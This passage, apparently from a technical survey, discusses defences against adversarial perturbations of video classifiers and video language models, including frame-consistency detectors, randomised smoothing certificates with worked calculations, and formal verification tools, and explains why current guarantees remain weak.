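Researchers working on video classifiers had earlier tried comparing neighbouring frames. One system, AdvIT, looks for altered frames that don't fit the movement around them. According to Wang and colleagues, a later system with a similar detector was tested only against black-box attacks. An attacker with more knowledge could make the perturbation vary smoothly over time. These checks also need closely spaced frames, so they would have to run before the sampler.

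### What can anyone guarantee?

The evidence for all the defences above comes from experiments, and a stronger attack may overturn it. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a model's answer for a particular input.

Randomised smoothing is the method that scales best to large networks. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved how far the input can then move without changing the winner. In its simpler form, the result is

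R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the winner's share of the votes, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. R limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1.

Joshi, Pham and colleagues (2022), in *Smooth-Reduce*, applied this to a classifier on UCF-101. They improved the certificates by combining the votes from overlapping stretches of each video, but describe the certified distances as still somewhat low. Their settings show how low. They used 1,000 noisy copies per video and allowed a failure probability of 0.001%. Even if all 1,000 votes agree, p can't exceed 0.989, so R can't exceed 2.3 with their strongest noise (σ = 1). A clip of only 16 frames at 112 by 112 pixels has about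 600,000 colour values, and changing each by a single level produces a change of length

√602,112 × 1/255 = 3.0

The best possible certificate would therefore not cover a change of one level across that clip, and attacks on video language models often use changes of 16 levels. Joshi and colleagues found that adding the noise often caused "catastrophic decreases in accuracy", and that running enough copies needed too much memory.

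A second approach calculates every output that the permitted inputs could produce. If none of these outputs changes the label, the classifier is safe within the limit. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe a set of altered videos as

original video + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

where each v is one direction in which the video may change and the limits on the α values keep the changes small. The software follows this set through the network layer by layer. On clips of four frames showing handwritten digits, it verified 7 of 10 at each limit from 1 to 3 levels, in under 40 seconds per clip on average. The other three remained undecided because the calculated sets were too loose. The software doesn't yet handle attention or models that write text word by word, which rules out current video language models.

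Robustness guarantees are easier to prove if the attacker has less freedom. *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks* (Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio, 2026) assumes that the attacker changes only some frames, or makes the same change to several consecutive ones. For example, if a first-layer unit subtracts one frame from the next, its output can move by 2ε when each pixel can change independently by ε, but it doesn't move when both frames get the same change. Calculating exactly how far the first layer's outputs can move gave up to 1.7 times the certified accuracy of earlier methods. The assumption fits a sticker or a fixed patch, but the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who changes each frame differently.

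Other video certificates cover different kinds of change. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) covers changes to the optical flow between frames. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* handles large video classifiers and long clips, but only for geometric changes.

Tumlin and colleagues also offer a statistical mode that treats the network as a black box, so the time it takes depends mainly on how long the network takes to run. For an object detector, 9,230 sample runs per property gave 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of new random inputs would stay within the predicted range. This is useful for random disturbances, but an attacker can deliberately search for an input in the remaining 0.1%.

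The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* notes that, for models that write their answers, the available certificates mostly apply to single parts such as the vision encoder. Certifying the whole path, from the mixing of vision and language to the finished text, is still difficult. Randomised smoothing could in principle work for yes-or-no questions, where votes are easy to count. Qwen3-VL took 0.16 seconds to give a short answer on driving videos, and at that speed 1,000 noisy copies would take 160 seconds. An open question such as "What goes into the pan after the onions?" would also need a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers count as the same vote.
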